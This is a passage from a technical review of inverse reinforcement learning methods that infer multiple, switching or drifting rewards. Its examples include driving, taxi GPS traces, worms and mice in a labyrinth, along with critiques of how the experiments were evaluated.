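Choi and Kim measured success by the expected value difference (EVD), which is the value of the best policy under the demonstrator's true reward minus the value of the policy that the inferred reward implies, both computed under the true reward. On the grid, with three true rewards and only a few trajectories for each, clustering brought little gain over fitting every trajectory separately. With more trajectories, both clustering methods did better than separate fitting, and the Dirichlet process beat EM whether EM had three, six or nine clusters.

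They then simulated three drivers on a highway. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right, while the third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver contributed three trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten datasets, and a lower EVD is better.

| Method | EVD | Clusters found | EVD on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | 0.52 | none | 0.41 |
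| EM, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when given the correct number of clusters. It often got stuck using only two, which forced drivers with different goals to share a reward and produced almost nine times the error of never pooling. Spare clusters helped by giving EM more ways to escape such solutions. A mixture therefore depends on good sorting. Bad sorting brings back the problem of the single shared reward and makes it harder to notice, because the output still contains several rewards.

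The third test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with three recordings from each of four players: an expert, a coin collector who avoids killing enemies, an enemy killer who avoids coins, and a speedster who avoids both. The Dirichlet process found five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's recordings with the expert's and split the enemy killer's recordings between two clusters, both of which reward killing enemies and penalise coins. EM mixed up the players more, even after 100 restarts.

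In this model, a new trajectory can form its own cluster, so it can reveal a goal that nobody had demonstrated before. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017) later clustered behaviour without fixing the number of rewards in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*. They argued that one reward may not be enough to explain even one person's behaviour, because human behaviour may be inherently inconsistent.

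### A label for every action

The mixtures above assign one reward to each trajectory, so they cannot represent a mouse that drinks and then goes home in a single visit. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead label each recorded state-action pair separately. They again use a Dirichlet process, so the number of labels is not fixed in advance.

A handful of actions is too little data to fit a full reward map, so Michini and How used simpler rewards. Each one is a subgoal, with a positive reward at one state and zero everywhere else. They also assumed that the demonstrator reaches every subgoal, so only states in the demonstrations can be subgoals. The algorithm can then work out the best behaviour for every candidate before its first round. In their timings, this preparation took 15 seconds, compared with about half a second for three older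 methods, but each round afterwards took 0.2 seconds, compared with one to three seconds for the older methods.

Michini and How tested their algorithm on a 20 × 20 grid where the agent visits four places in turn and ends where it began. Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum margin planning and Bayesian IRL never converged on recordings of this task, but the new algorithm found all four subgoals. On recordings that came from a single reward, it performed about as well as the older methods. Both tests were scored by the number of recorded actions that the learned policy got wrong. A model that can explain each action by a different goal has an advantage on that score, so the correct subgoals are better evidence for the algorithm than its low error.

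The labels don't depend on time, so shuffling all the actions in the recordings would leave the result unchanged, as it would for a single reward in Bayesian IRL. In the corridor, the model would identify some right turns as aimed at the port and some left turns as aimed at home, but not that the mouse drinks first. Michini and How suggest that a robot could follow the subgoals in the order of the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) later added time to the subgoal model itself.

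Independent labels also make it too easy to treat noise as a change of goal. If the mouse takes a single step towards home while walking to the port, it could have made a mistake, or it could have wanted to go home for just that step. A mistake is usually more plausible, because goals tend to last. A model can use that fact only if each step's label depends on the previous one.

### Labels that persist: hidden Markov chains

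A hidden Markov chain provides this dependence. The label $z_t$ at step $t$ takes one of $K$ values, and $\tau(j,k)$ is the probability that it moves from $j$ to $k$ between one step and the next. Writing $\pi_k$ for the Boltzmann policy under reward $k$, the probability of a trajectory's actions is

$$\sum_{z_1, \dots, z_T} \rho_{z_1}\, \pi_{z_1}(a_1 \mid s_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} \tau(z_{t-1}, z_t)\, \pi_{z_t}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

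With two rewards and 20 steps, this sum has over a million terms. The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing them. A forward pass computes $f_t(k)$, the probability of the actions up to step $t$ together with the label being $k$ at that step. A backward pass computes $b_t(k)$, the probability of all later actions if the label at step $t$ is $k$:

$$f_t(k) = \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_j f_{t-1}(j)\, \tau(j,k)$$

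$$b_t(j) = \sum_k \tau(j,k)\, \pi_k(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\, b_{t+1}(k)$$

The forward pass starts from $f_1(k) = \rho_k\, \pi_k(a_1 \mid s_1)$ and the backward pass from $b_T(k) = 1$. Given the whole trajectory, the probability that the label was $k$ at step $t$ is $f_t(k)\, b_t(k)$ divided by the sum of the same product over all labels. The computation grows as $K^2 T$ instead of $K^T$.

Suppose the mouse from the EM example stays in the same state, thirsty or rested, from one choice to the next with probability 0.9. It picks water, then home, then water. After two choices, the probability that it was thirsty at the second is 0.041/(0.041 + 0.081), or 34%, so a change of mind looks likely. The third choice raises this probability to 70%, so the trip home looks like a slip. If the mouse's state were drawn independently at each choice, with both states equally likely, the probability would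 be 10% regardless of the first and third choices.

Surana and Srivastava brought this chain into IRL in 2014. Surana and Tannenbaum (2015) describe the work in *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments*, a final report to the US Air Force on surveillance research. The model, which they call a switched Markov decision process, has a separate reward for each mode and a Markov chain that picks the mode. Its prior, a "sticky" hierarchical Dirichlet process, leaves the number of modes open, as Choi and Kim's does, and adds extra probability to staying in the current mode. Without that addition, such a prior does little to discourage frequent switching between modes.

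The test used a simulated town with three destinations. Some agents switched between destinations along the way, in a pattern that Surana and Tannenbaum describe as deceptive. The sticky model found three clusters of rewards, one for each destination. No single reward explained the data, so Bayesian IRL with one reward moved randomly among the possible rewards until it got stuck. Its log-likelihood on the training data was also much lower. When predicting where a switching agent would go, the sticky model identified the pattern early and predicted the path correctly, while the single-reward model kept changing its classification and failed. The agents were simulated to switch exactly as the sticky model assumes, so the experiment shows that the algorithm works but not whether real people behave this way.

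### Switches that depend on the place

In Surana and Srivastava's chain, the probability of switching rewards is the same in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets it depend on the state, replacing $\tau(j,k)$ with $\tau(j,s,k)$, the probability of switching from reward $j$ to reward $k$ in state $s$. In the paper's example, a driver plans to take the motorway to lunch but changes route after seeing that an electronic toll has come into effect.

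If the researcher has recorded nothing about what triggers switches, the algorithm estimates a separate set of probabilities for every state in the recordings. In the mouse maze, two rewards and 127 nodes would need 254 of them. If there is a list of features $\varphi_s$ that could trigger a switch, such as a toll, the model uses a logistic formula with weights $\omega$:

$$\tau(j,s,k) = \frac{\exp(\omega_{jk} \cdot \varphi_s)}{1 + \sum_{l \ne 0} \exp(\omega_{jl} \cdot \varphi_s)} \quad \text{for } k \ne 0$$

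Reward 0 is an arbitrary reference and takes the remaining probability. With two features and two rewards, this needs only four weights, and it gives predictions for places that no demonstrator visited.

EM fits everything. The E step is the forward-backward calculation with $\tau(j,s,k)$ in place of $\tau(j,k)$. The M step then estimates each part of the model separately:

- Each reward comes from IRL on all the actions, where every action counts in proportion to the probability that this reward was in force at that step.
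- Each switching probability in a state is the expected number of switches from $j$ to $k$ there, divided by the expected number of arrivals there with reward $j$. With features, gradient ascent on $\omega$ replaces this division.

The Viterbi algorithm, a related procedure, then finds the most probable sequence of labels, which divides each trajectory into segments with one goal each.

The 2011 mixture is a special case. Suppose $\tau(j,s,j) = 1$ in every state, so that no reward ever gives way to another. Every label sequence that contains a switch then has probability zero, and of the $K^T$ terms in the sum only the $K$ constant sequences remain:

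$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is one trajectory's factor in the likelihood of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. The label probabilities from the forward-backward step no longer vary with $t$ and equal $q_{ij}$, so the M step for the rewards is also the same. Nguyen and colleagues used this version with a fixed label as the baseline in their experiments. At the other extreme, if the next label doesn't depend on the present one, the sum factors into separate terms for each step, and the model ignores order, as Michini and How's does.

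#### Two grids and 59 taxis

The first test was a 5 × 5 grid with land and water. The simulated expert sometimes preferred to walk on land and sometimes in water, and could switch at only two places, with probability 0.5 in one direction and 0.7 in the other. In the second grid, an expert heading for a destination met barriers and turned back at each one with probability 0.27. Nguyen and colleagues removed all trajectories that passed one barrier, and the logistic formula still estimated the switching probability there almost correctly. In both grids, the full model's log-likelihood was close to that of the expert's true policy, and the frozen version's was much lower.

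The third test used GPS traces from 59 taxis making the same journey in Singapore, on a network of 193 road segments. Each segment was described by which of six roads it belonged to and its distance from the destination. Switches between rewards could depend on the taxi's speed. With two rewards, the model found one that favoured driving straight to the destination and one that favoured a detour along either of two other roads. Drivers going straight there rarely switched. Drivers on a detour tended to stay on it at low speed and abandon it at high speed. The frozen model also found two rewards, but both favoured going straight to the destination.

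Nguyen and colleagues also tried three rewards, but two of them came out similar, so they kept two. They did not ask the drivers what they had intended. The full model had the higher log-likelihood, but this was computed on all 59 trips, including the ones used for fitting, so part of its lead may come from its extra parameters.

#### What the reviewers doubted

The machine-learning conference NIPS published the paper's anonymous reviews with the authors' reply, and several of the objections apply to all models of this kind. One reviewer asked why the taxis needed two rewards when speed could be a feature of a single reward. Nguyen and colleagues answered that an agent plans around the features of its reward, but drivers learn how fast traffic is moving on a road only by driving on it, so they can't plan a route around its speed. This convinced the reviewer that the setting made sense.

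The answer also justifies a feature that all the switching models above share. Each policy $\pi_k$ comes from planning as if reward $k$ would last forever, so the agent never anticipates its own switches. This assumption fits a driver surprised by a toll better than it fits a mouse that leaves the port after every drink and could learn to expect the switch.

Another reviewer made a version of the larger-state argument. If the researcher knows the number of rewards, they can add the index of the current one to the state. Because the index is hidden, the result is a partially observable decision process, for which IRL methods already existed. The authors replied that those methods need a model of how observations depend on the hidden state, which would be hard to specify or learn here. A simpler reply is that in a partially observable process the agent itself is uncertain about the state, whereas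 a driver knows where they want to go and only the researcher doesn't. Surana and Tannenbaum draw the same distinction for noisy camera tracks, where the observer is unsure of a person's position but the person isn't.

A third reviewer thought that the grids had so few features that a single reward was bound to fail, and that a richer one might have explained the behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that more features would sometimes be enough, but said that they had chosen problems where no single reward explains a whole trajectory. Their reply leaves open how common such problems are. The same reviewer objected to scoring the method by the likelihood it maximises, and would have preferred the value of the resulting policy. Nguyen and colleagues replied that real data rarely come with true rewards. The true rewards were known in the two simulated grids, though, so a test like Choi and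 Kim's EVD would have been possible there.

Despite these doubts, the model had successors. Ke and colleagues list the 2011, 2014 and 2015 papers among the forerunners of the models that researchers now fit to mouse behavior.

### Clustering agents without a model of the environment

Work also continued on the mixture with one label per trajectory. All the methods described so far need the transition probabilities, or at least a simulator, and most of them repeatedly solve a planning problem. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, set out to use recordings alone. They also assume that the researcher knows who produced each trajectory, and they cluster agents instead of trajectories. All of one person's recordings therefore share one reward, so the method cannot detect when a person's goals differ from day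 to day.

It begins by fitting a policy with parameters $\vartheta$ to each agent's actions, without any reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\omega$, the value of the policy is $\omega \cdot \psi(\vartheta)$, where $\psi(\vartheta)$ are its feature expectations. An agent that is already doing as well as it can under its reward gains nothing from a small change to its policy, so the gradient of this value must be zero:

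$$\nabla_\vartheta \psi(\vartheta)\, \omega = 0$$

The matrix $\nabla_\vartheta \psi(\vartheta)$ can be estimated from recordings alone, and IRL becomes a search for weights that this matrix sends to zero. With limited data, the estimate is noisy and usually no weights do so exactly. Ramponi and colleagues treat the error as Gaussian. They look for the weights that need the smallest correction to the estimate, where corrections count less in entries that the data determine poorly. The size of the correction needed for each $\omega$ defines the likelihood of each agent's data under that $\omega$. The EM steps are then the same as in 2011, with agents in place of trajectories.

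They tested the new method on the puddle grid again. One agent ignored the puddles. Three others avoided them, but one of these always set off upwards, one downwards, and one in either direction at random. These three behaved differently but had the same goal, so a method that groups agents by similar behaviour would separate them. The new method grouped the agents by goal more accurately than the 2011 algorithm did. It also benefited from pooling recordings, since it could recover the right weights from the upward and downward agents together but not from the upward agent alone. It took about 1.3 seconds with five demonstrations per agent, against 61 seconds for the older algorithm.

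Ramponi and colleagues also used the method to infer why people retweet, with data from 14 Twitter accounts and 468,304 tweets from the accounts they followed, collected between November 2018 and January 2019. They assumed that a user sees each tweet with probability 0.01, and they set the number of clusters to three. In one cluster of four accounts, the inferred reward gave tweet popularity a weight of 0.78. Those accounts belonged to a bot, a company and two human-resources managers. This grouping is suggestive because the algorithm had no information about who was behind the accounts, but its accuracy can't be measured with only 14 accounts whose true intentions are unknown.

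Economists had the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, their version of IRL. They call unrecorded differences between people unobserved heterogeneity, and a standard way to model it is also a finite mixture. Each person belongs to one of a few hidden types with its own preferences, and the likelihood averages over the types. Like Ramponi and colleagues, economists usually know which choices belong to the same person, and they typically keep that person's type fixed throughout the data. Their mixture therefore separates people who want different things, but it treats someone who changed their mind as a single type with noisy preferences.

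## 2018 to 2022: animal behaviour and rewards that drift smoothly

Engineers built the models with several rewards for applications involving drivers, robots and surveillance cameras. Neuroscientists, who often have hours of recordings of an animal but cannot ask it what it wants, started using IRL later. They too began with fixed rewards.

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied IRL to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which they believed was its first use on a freely moving animal. Worms raised at 20 °C later seek out that temperature if they had plenty of food and avoid it if they had none. The researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end and tracked individual worms for an hour. They described a worm's state by its temperature and how fast that temperature was changing,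 because a worm cannot know where on the plate it is.

Their worm has no list of actions. Left to itself, it drifts from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s)$. It can make some next states more likely, at a cost that grows with the departure from drifting. If $v$ is the value of a state, the best policy is

$$\pi(s' \mid s) = \frac{p(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')}}{\sum_{y} p(y \mid s)\, e^{v(y)}}$$

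A worm that only drifted might be equally likely to get warmer or cooler. If the value $v$ of the warmer state is higher by log 3, the worm instead gets warmer 75% of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted $v$ by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large differences between neighbouring states, and calculated the reward from $v$.

For fed worms, the fitted function peaked at 20 °C with no change in temperature. Below 20 °C it was higher for warming, and above 20 °C it was higher for cooling. For starved worms, the function dipped at 20 °C and did not depend on the rate of temperature change. As an outside check, the researchers used worms without the AFD neurons, which sense the rate of change, and the dependence on that rate disappeared from the fitted function.

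The two groups got separate functions because the experimenters had fed one and starved the other, much as Abbeel and Ng had sorted their driving styles by hand. Within a group, a single $v$ had to cover every worm for the whole hour. The plates had no food, so the fed worms may have grown hungry during the recording, and a fixed reward would have averaged over any resulting change in preference.

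### Seven hours in the dark

The labyrinth of Rosenberg and colleagues gave the mice many more choices. A short tunnel led from the home cage into a maze that forked six times on the way to any dead end. Its 63 junctions and 64 dead ends make up the 127 nodes. Each of 20 mice had the cage and maze to itself for seven hours in darkness, while an infrared camera filmed from below. Ten mice had had their water restricted for up to a day, and a port at one dead end gave them water a drop at a time. The other ten had water in the cage and got none in the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues left one of these out of their analysis because it barely entered the maze.

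All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drinks they usually took the shortest path, which requires six correct choices in a row, and by late in the night about 75% of their runs to the port were perfect. In at least five of the ten, some aspect of performance improved suddenly.

Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the time in the maze into three modes: walking directly to the water and staying there, walking directly to the exit, and everything else, which they called exploring. The thirsty mice spent 84% of their maze time exploring, and the others spent 95%. Thirsty mice began about half of their visits by going to the water, and after a drink they went on to explore in about 90% of cases. A reward that covers only water and home therefore leaves out most of what these mice did.

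Exploring mice were also partly predictable. For example, they rarely turned back and tended to alternate left and right turns. With three equally likely ways out of a junction, the uncertainty about the next move would be 1.58 bits. A model that used about four recent locations reduced it to 1.24 bits.

In *A reinforcement-based mechanism for discontinuous learning*, Reddy examined the mice's sudden improvements, which seem at odds with the gradual build-up of value in reinforcement learning. In a side analysis, Reddy inferred the mice's rewards using the 2008 maximum-entropy method, which keeps the reward fixed.

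### Goal maps with moving weights

Ashwood and colleagues thought that the fixed reward was one reason why neuroscientists had made so little use of IRL, since thirst, tiredness and curiosity all change. Their dynamic IRL (DIRL) gives the reward a time index:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a goal map, a fixed list of how much reward each place offers. A water map might have a large value at the port and almost nothing elsewhere. The weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ sets how much map $k$ contributes to the reward at step $t$. At each step, the mouse follows the Boltzmann policy for that step's reward, planning as if the reward would stay the same.

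Setting a separate reward for every place at every step would take $|S| \times T$ numbers, where $|S|$ is the number of places and $T$ the number of steps. Goal maps take $(|S| + T)K$ numbers, where $K$ is the number of maps. With 127 places, 20 steps and two maps, that is 294 numbers instead of 2,540.

The weights also have a prior, a Gaussian random walk:

$$\alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

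Ashwood and colleagues chose this prior because they expected thirst, hunger and fatigue to change slowly compared with single decisions. At each step, the prior subtracts $(\alpha_{k,t} - \alpha_{k,t-1})^2 / 2\sigma^2$ from the log-probability that the fit maximises. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a weight that falls from 2 to 0 in a single step lowers the log-probability by 32, and the same fall spread evenly over four steps lowers it by 8. With 160 trajectories, the fit still favours the sudden fall if it improves the log-likelihood over the gradual one by more than 0.15 per trajectory.

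The model has no separate noise parameter, so it uses small weights to describe both a mouse that has lost interest in everything and one that has become careless.

To fit the model, Ashwood and colleagues start from random maps and weights and alternate between two steps. They first hold the weights fixed and improve the maps by gradient ascent:

$$u^* = \arg\max_u \ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \log \pi_t(a_{it} \mid s_{it}) - \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$$

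Then they hold the maps fixed and improve the weights:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_\alpha \ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \log \pi_t(a_{it} \mid s_{it}) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{k,t} (\alpha_{k,t} - \alpha_{k,t-1})^2$$

Here $\alpha_{k,0} = 0$, and the second formula leaves out a term that is constant when $\sigma$ is fixed. Both steps repeat until the result stops changing. For about 4,000 decisions in the maze, this took 20 minutes on a laptop.

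### One schedule for every trajectory

In both formulas, the recorded states and actions are indexed by trajectory $i$, but the policy $\pi_t$ and the weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ are not. Every trajectory in the dataset therefore has the same reward at its fifth second, and the same reward at its tenth. Dynamic IRL lets the reward change over time but still assumes that all demonstrations share it.

The data term can also be written as a sum over counts. If $n_t(s,a)$ is the number of trajectories in which a mouse took action $a$ in place $s$ at step $t$, then

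$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \log \pi_t(a_{it} \mid s_{it}) = \sum_t \sum_{s,a} n_t(s,a) \log \pi_t(a \mid s)$$

Bayesian IRL reduced the recordings to one table of counts, while dynamic IRL keeps one table for each step. Dynamic IRL can therefore distinguish a group of mice that drinks and then goes home from a group that does the reverse. But like Abbeel and Ng's average, its tables do not show which steps belonged to the same visit.

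This matters when mice change their minds at different times. Suppose ten agents choose repeatedly between water and home. Each picks water with probability 0.9 until it switches, and home with probability 0.9 afterwards. Two agents switch after each of the first five choices, so all ten have switched by the sixth. The single preference for water that best fits all ten agents, in log-odds, is then 2.2, 1.0, 0.3, −0.3, −1.0 and −2.2 at the six choices. This shared preference declines smoothly even though every agent switched abruptly.

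Some visits to the labyrinth began with a run to the port and others with exploration, so Ashwood and colleagues looked for trajectories with similar goals and a similar time course before they fitted anything. They wrote each visit as a string, with one character for the node at each second, and measured the distance between two visits by the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. A clustering algorithm then grouped visits that were close together. They kept the largest cluster for each cohort, with 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. To make the lengths equal, they cut long visits short and extended short ones with time at home.

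The thirsty mice made over 100 visits each, so the 200 trajectories are less than a fifth of the total. The clustering also removed roughly the first 25 visits of each animal, when the mice were still learning. The remaining trajectories were very uniform, with 199 of the 200 reaching the port within eight steps. They look like the quick runs to the water that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, which took up only a small part of the mice's time in the maze.

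### What the maps showed

Before applying the method to mice, Ashwood and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated trajectories of 50 steps on a 5 × 5 grid, where the true rewards were known. One map rewarded a home corner and the other a water square, and the weights shifted from water to home at around step 25. The method, fitted to 80% of the trajectories, accurately recovered the maps, weights and rewards. Held-out log-likelihood was equally good with two and three maps, so it could not identify the correct number. Results were similar in a simulated 127-node labyrinth. The method assumes that all agents follow the same schedule, and the simulated agents did, so these tests do not show how well it works when schedules differ.

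For the thirsty mice, held-out performance levelled off at two maps, and a third map only repeated the water map. One map had large values at the port and the other at home. The water weight began high and fell while the home weight rose, so home became more rewarding than the port after about six seconds.

Ashwood and colleagues explain the change by satiation and fatigue. That seems doubtful, because the trajectories last about 20 seconds, and by the sixth second a mouse that had been short of water for up to a day had drunk at most one small drop. The port's 90-second pause between drops is a simpler explanation, since a mouse that has just emptied the port has no reason to stay there, however thirsty it is. If so, the inferred reward changes because the state does not record whether the port has water, and the mouse's thirst may have hardly changed.

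The result for the other cohort is more interesting, because the experimenters did not know in advance what these mice were after. Dynamic IRL again found two maps. One was a home map, whose weight increased over the visit. Ashwood and colleagues called the other an "explore" map. It rewarded many places in the maze, especially one near the entrance, and gave home a very low value. The explore map's weight was positive at the start, when the mice left home. The water port, which gave these mice nothing, had almost the same reward as the average place. That is a useful check, since the method had no information about which cohort could drink.

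An explore map is still an odd way to describe exploring, because it assigns reward to places, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues found that the next turn depends on where the mouse has just been. A reward that depends only on the current place and time cannot express a preference for not turning back.

The split into maps also deserves less trust than the total reward. Ashwood and colleagues note that scaling a map up and its weights down leaves the reward unchanged. A wider family of changes does too. Take the water map and the home map, and replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Do the same with the weights. The reward at every place and step stays exactly as it was:

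$$\frac{(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)(u_1 + u_2)}{2} + \frac{(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)(u_1 - u_2)}{2} = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2$$

Both penalties in the fit also stay the same, because all the weights have the same $\sigma$. The data therefore support a water map and a home map no better than one map that gives both places positive reward and another that gives water positive reward and home negative reward. The curves of total reward over time do not have this problem, though at each step they are fixed only up to a constant.

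### The comparison with fixed rewards

Ashwood and colleagues compared dynamic IRL with two methods that fit one fixed reward, the 2008 maximum-entropy method and a later version that uses a neural network for the reward. They fitted each method to 80% of the trajectories and scored it on the rest. Dynamic IRL did much better for both cohorts.

In a second test, they measured the gap by simulating 200 eight-step visits from each model fitted to the thirsty mice and counting how many reached the water.

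| Source of the trajectories | Reached the water port, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Real mice | 199 |
| Dynamic IRL | 191 |
| Maximum entropy, fixed reward | 0 |
| Neural network, fixed reward | 0 |

Ashwood and colleagues were surprised that simulated mice with fixed rewards never got there. The likely reason is that the mouse leaves home in the first second of a visit and stays there at the end, sometimes for several seconds of added padding. One fixed reward has to explain both choices, and if staying is more common, a simulated mouse may never set off. This is the same pooling problem as in the 20 choices between water and home, but in a real dataset.

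The comparison has weaknesses. The held-out trajectories used to score the models were also used to choose settings such as the discount factor and the number of maps, which favours models with more settings. They also came from the same cluster as the trajectories used for fitting, so the scores measure how well each method predicts one uniform kind of visit, which suits a model with a shared schedule. The fixed-reward methods also came from separate software. Dynamic IRL with constant weights would have been a cleaner control, because it would have differed only in whether the reward could change. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a result of 191 against 0, but the margin on the mice's other visits could be quite different.

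### Limits and successors

Ashwood and colleagues name three limits of their method. It needs over a hundred trajectories, because a single decision may give no information about which goal is active. It learns a separate value for every place in every map, which would not scale to much larger environments. They suggest using a neural network to summarise the places. The method also assumes that the mice follow the Boltzmann policy.

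Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), two of whom worked on the 2022 model, point out two more of its limitations in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The model has to pool trajectories from several animals, which rules out following one animal over a long period, and it has no explicit way to represent distinct states of behaviour. They add that its weights had looked like discrete switches even though the model favours smooth change. By then, researchers disagreed about whether rewards drift or switch, and *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* had already proposed discrete rewards.

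Their new model gives the mouse a hidden state that follows a Markov chain, with one reward map per state, much like the surveillance model of Surana and Srivastava. Because the chain can switch at any moment, the visits no longer have to follow a common schedule, and the researchers could drop the clustering. They fitted each of the ten thirsty mice separately, using 6,600 to 19,000 recorded steps per animal and leaving out the first 20 minutes. In a simulated grid, a single trajectory of 5,000 steps was enough to recover the maps.

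Three maps were typically enough for each mouse. One was always a water map, active about 30% to 40% of the time, and the other two were for exploration. Five mice used all three maps about equally, while the other five mostly used the water map and one exploration map. The earlier analysis had found no exploration in thirsty mice, most likely because the clustering had removed it.

The 30% to 40% is not directly comparable with the time that Rosenberg and colleagues counted as drinking. They counted only direct walks to the port and time spent there, whereas Jha and colleagues counted every step at which the water map was the most probable one.

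*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study in this line, no longer assumes one kind of change. Its framework lets rewards either switch or change gradually with experience. For mice hunting crickets, the framework inferred a few objectives that the animals switched between during a single hunt. For mice learning a labyrinth with cues, it traced how their rewards changed as they learned. The 2022 analysis had left out this learning stage, along with each animal's first visits.

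## 2023 to 2026: discrete switches and memory

In dynamic IRL, the reward drifts smoothly and follows the same schedule on every visit. From 2023, researchers returned to the older idea of a hidden label that switches between a few fixed rewards, and fitted it to the same mouse data. The three main models, HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM, differ mostly in what determines the chance of a switch. In HIQL, it depends only on the current label. SWIRL adds the mouse's location, and PRISM uses a neural network that summarises everything the mouse has done so far.

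### HIQL: a Markov chain over goals

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, from a group at the University of Freiburg, introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL). A reward that is free to change is ambiguous at every time step, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* points out. HIQL limits this freedom by allowing only $K$ rewards and switching between them with a hidden Markov chain, much like the one Surana and Srivastava used in 2014. The Freiburg group considered the 2014 model's Bayesian inference too slow for even moderately sized problems, and preferred to set $K$ by hand so that the researcher decides how finely to divide the behaviour.

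Let $q_{it}(k)$ be the probability that reward $k$ was in force at step $t$ of trajectory $i$, given the whole trajectory. Let $q_{it}(j,k)$ be the probability that the label went from $j$ to $k$ between steps $t-1$ and $t$. Each round of EM does the following:

1. In the E step, the forward-backward algorithm computes both sets of probabilities from the current rewards and switching probabilities.
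2. The starting probability of reward $k$ becomes the average of $q_{i1}(k)$ over the trajectories.
3. The switching probability $\tau(j,k)$ becomes the expected number of moves from $j$ to $k$, divided by the expected number of steps spent in $j$ before a move:

$$\tau(j,k) = \frac{\sum_{i,t} q_{it}(j,k)}{\sum_{i,t} q_{i,t-1}(j)}$$

4. Each reward comes from single-reward IRL on all the actions, with each action weighted by $q_{it}(k)$.

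For the last step, the group used inverse action-value iteration (IAVI), which some of its members had helped develop in 2020. IAVI keeps the Boltzmann rule but plans with the ordinary maximum instead of the soft one. It solves the planning problem only once, which can make it several orders of magnitude faster than maximum-entropy IRL.

Suppose the mice turned right at the junction six times and left four times. The E step gives each right turn a 90% chance of coming from a thirsty mouse, and each left turn a 20% chance. The right turns count for 5.4 and the left turns for 0.8, so the thirsty policy turns right 87% of the time. IAVI solves for a reward that reproduces the weighted proportions of actions in every place. Such a reward always exists if it can differ for every action in every place, for the same reason that Cao and colleagues' log-policy reward fits any behaviour.

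HIQL's rewards have this form, so they put no constraint on the fit. With $K = 1$, HIQL predicts that a mouse will choose each action as often as the recorded mice did in the same place. With $K = 2$, it has two tables of these action frequencies and a rule for switching between them. The rewards help to interpret the tables and to predict behaviour in a changed maze. But a held-out score from the same maze cannot test the rewards, because the tables alone would score just as well.

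### What beat dynamic IRL

The Freiburg group compared HIQL with dynamic IRL on a simulated 5 × 5 grid with barriers. The expert began by heading for the far corner. At each barrier it had a 30% chance of switching between this goal and returning to the start, and at the eighth step it had a 50% chance of giving up and going back. With two rewards, HIQL predicted held-out behaviour almost as well as the expert's true policy did, while a second map improved dynamic IRL only slightly. Varying dynamic IRL's $\sigma$, which controls how fast its weights can move, from 0.01 to 10 made little difference. The group concluded that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth one.

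The experiment does not isolate that question, because HIQL with one reward already beat dynamic IRL with one map, and neither model can change its reward in that case. The group credited their solver, but the type of reward is probably part of the explanation. Dynamic IRL assigns one reward to each place, whereas HIQL assigns one to each action in each place. In the corridor, three place rewards would have to account for six independent probabilities, while nine action rewards can match all six.

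The two models also differ in whether trajectories can change at different times. HIQL gives each trajectory its own sequence of labels, while dynamic IRL uses one set of weights for all of them. The simulated experts met barriers at different steps, so they switched at different steps. A large $\sigma$ lets the shared weights jump, but only at the same step for every trajectory, which may be why changing $\sigma$ did so little. A cleaner test would give each trajectory its own drifting weights and both models the same type of reward before comparing drift with switches. The simulated experts also switched abruptly by design, so the grid could not have favoured drift.

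The comparison was less one-sided on error in the inferred behaviour than on likelihood. HIQL had an expected value difference (EVD) of 5.58 on the outward goal and 6.39 on the return. Dynamic IRL with $\sigma = 0.1$ had an EVD of 2.97 on the outward goal, about half of HIQL's, but did badly on the return.

For the labyrinth, the Freiburg group reused the 200 and 207 clustered trajectories, about 20 steps each, from the dynamic IRL study. HIQL again had the higher held-out score for both cohorts. The group ran it from ten random starting points and kept the run that did best on the test data, so the scores are somewhat inflated. Two intentions gave the best BIC for both cohorts. In thirsty mice, the intentions were "thirsty", which led straight to the port, and "tired", which led back to the entrance. The mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than the reverse.

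The probability of the thirsty intention falls gradually when averaged over the visits, although HIQL allows only sudden changes within a visit. A smooth average is therefore compatible with either sudden or gradual change, as it was for the ten agents who stopped choosing water at different times.

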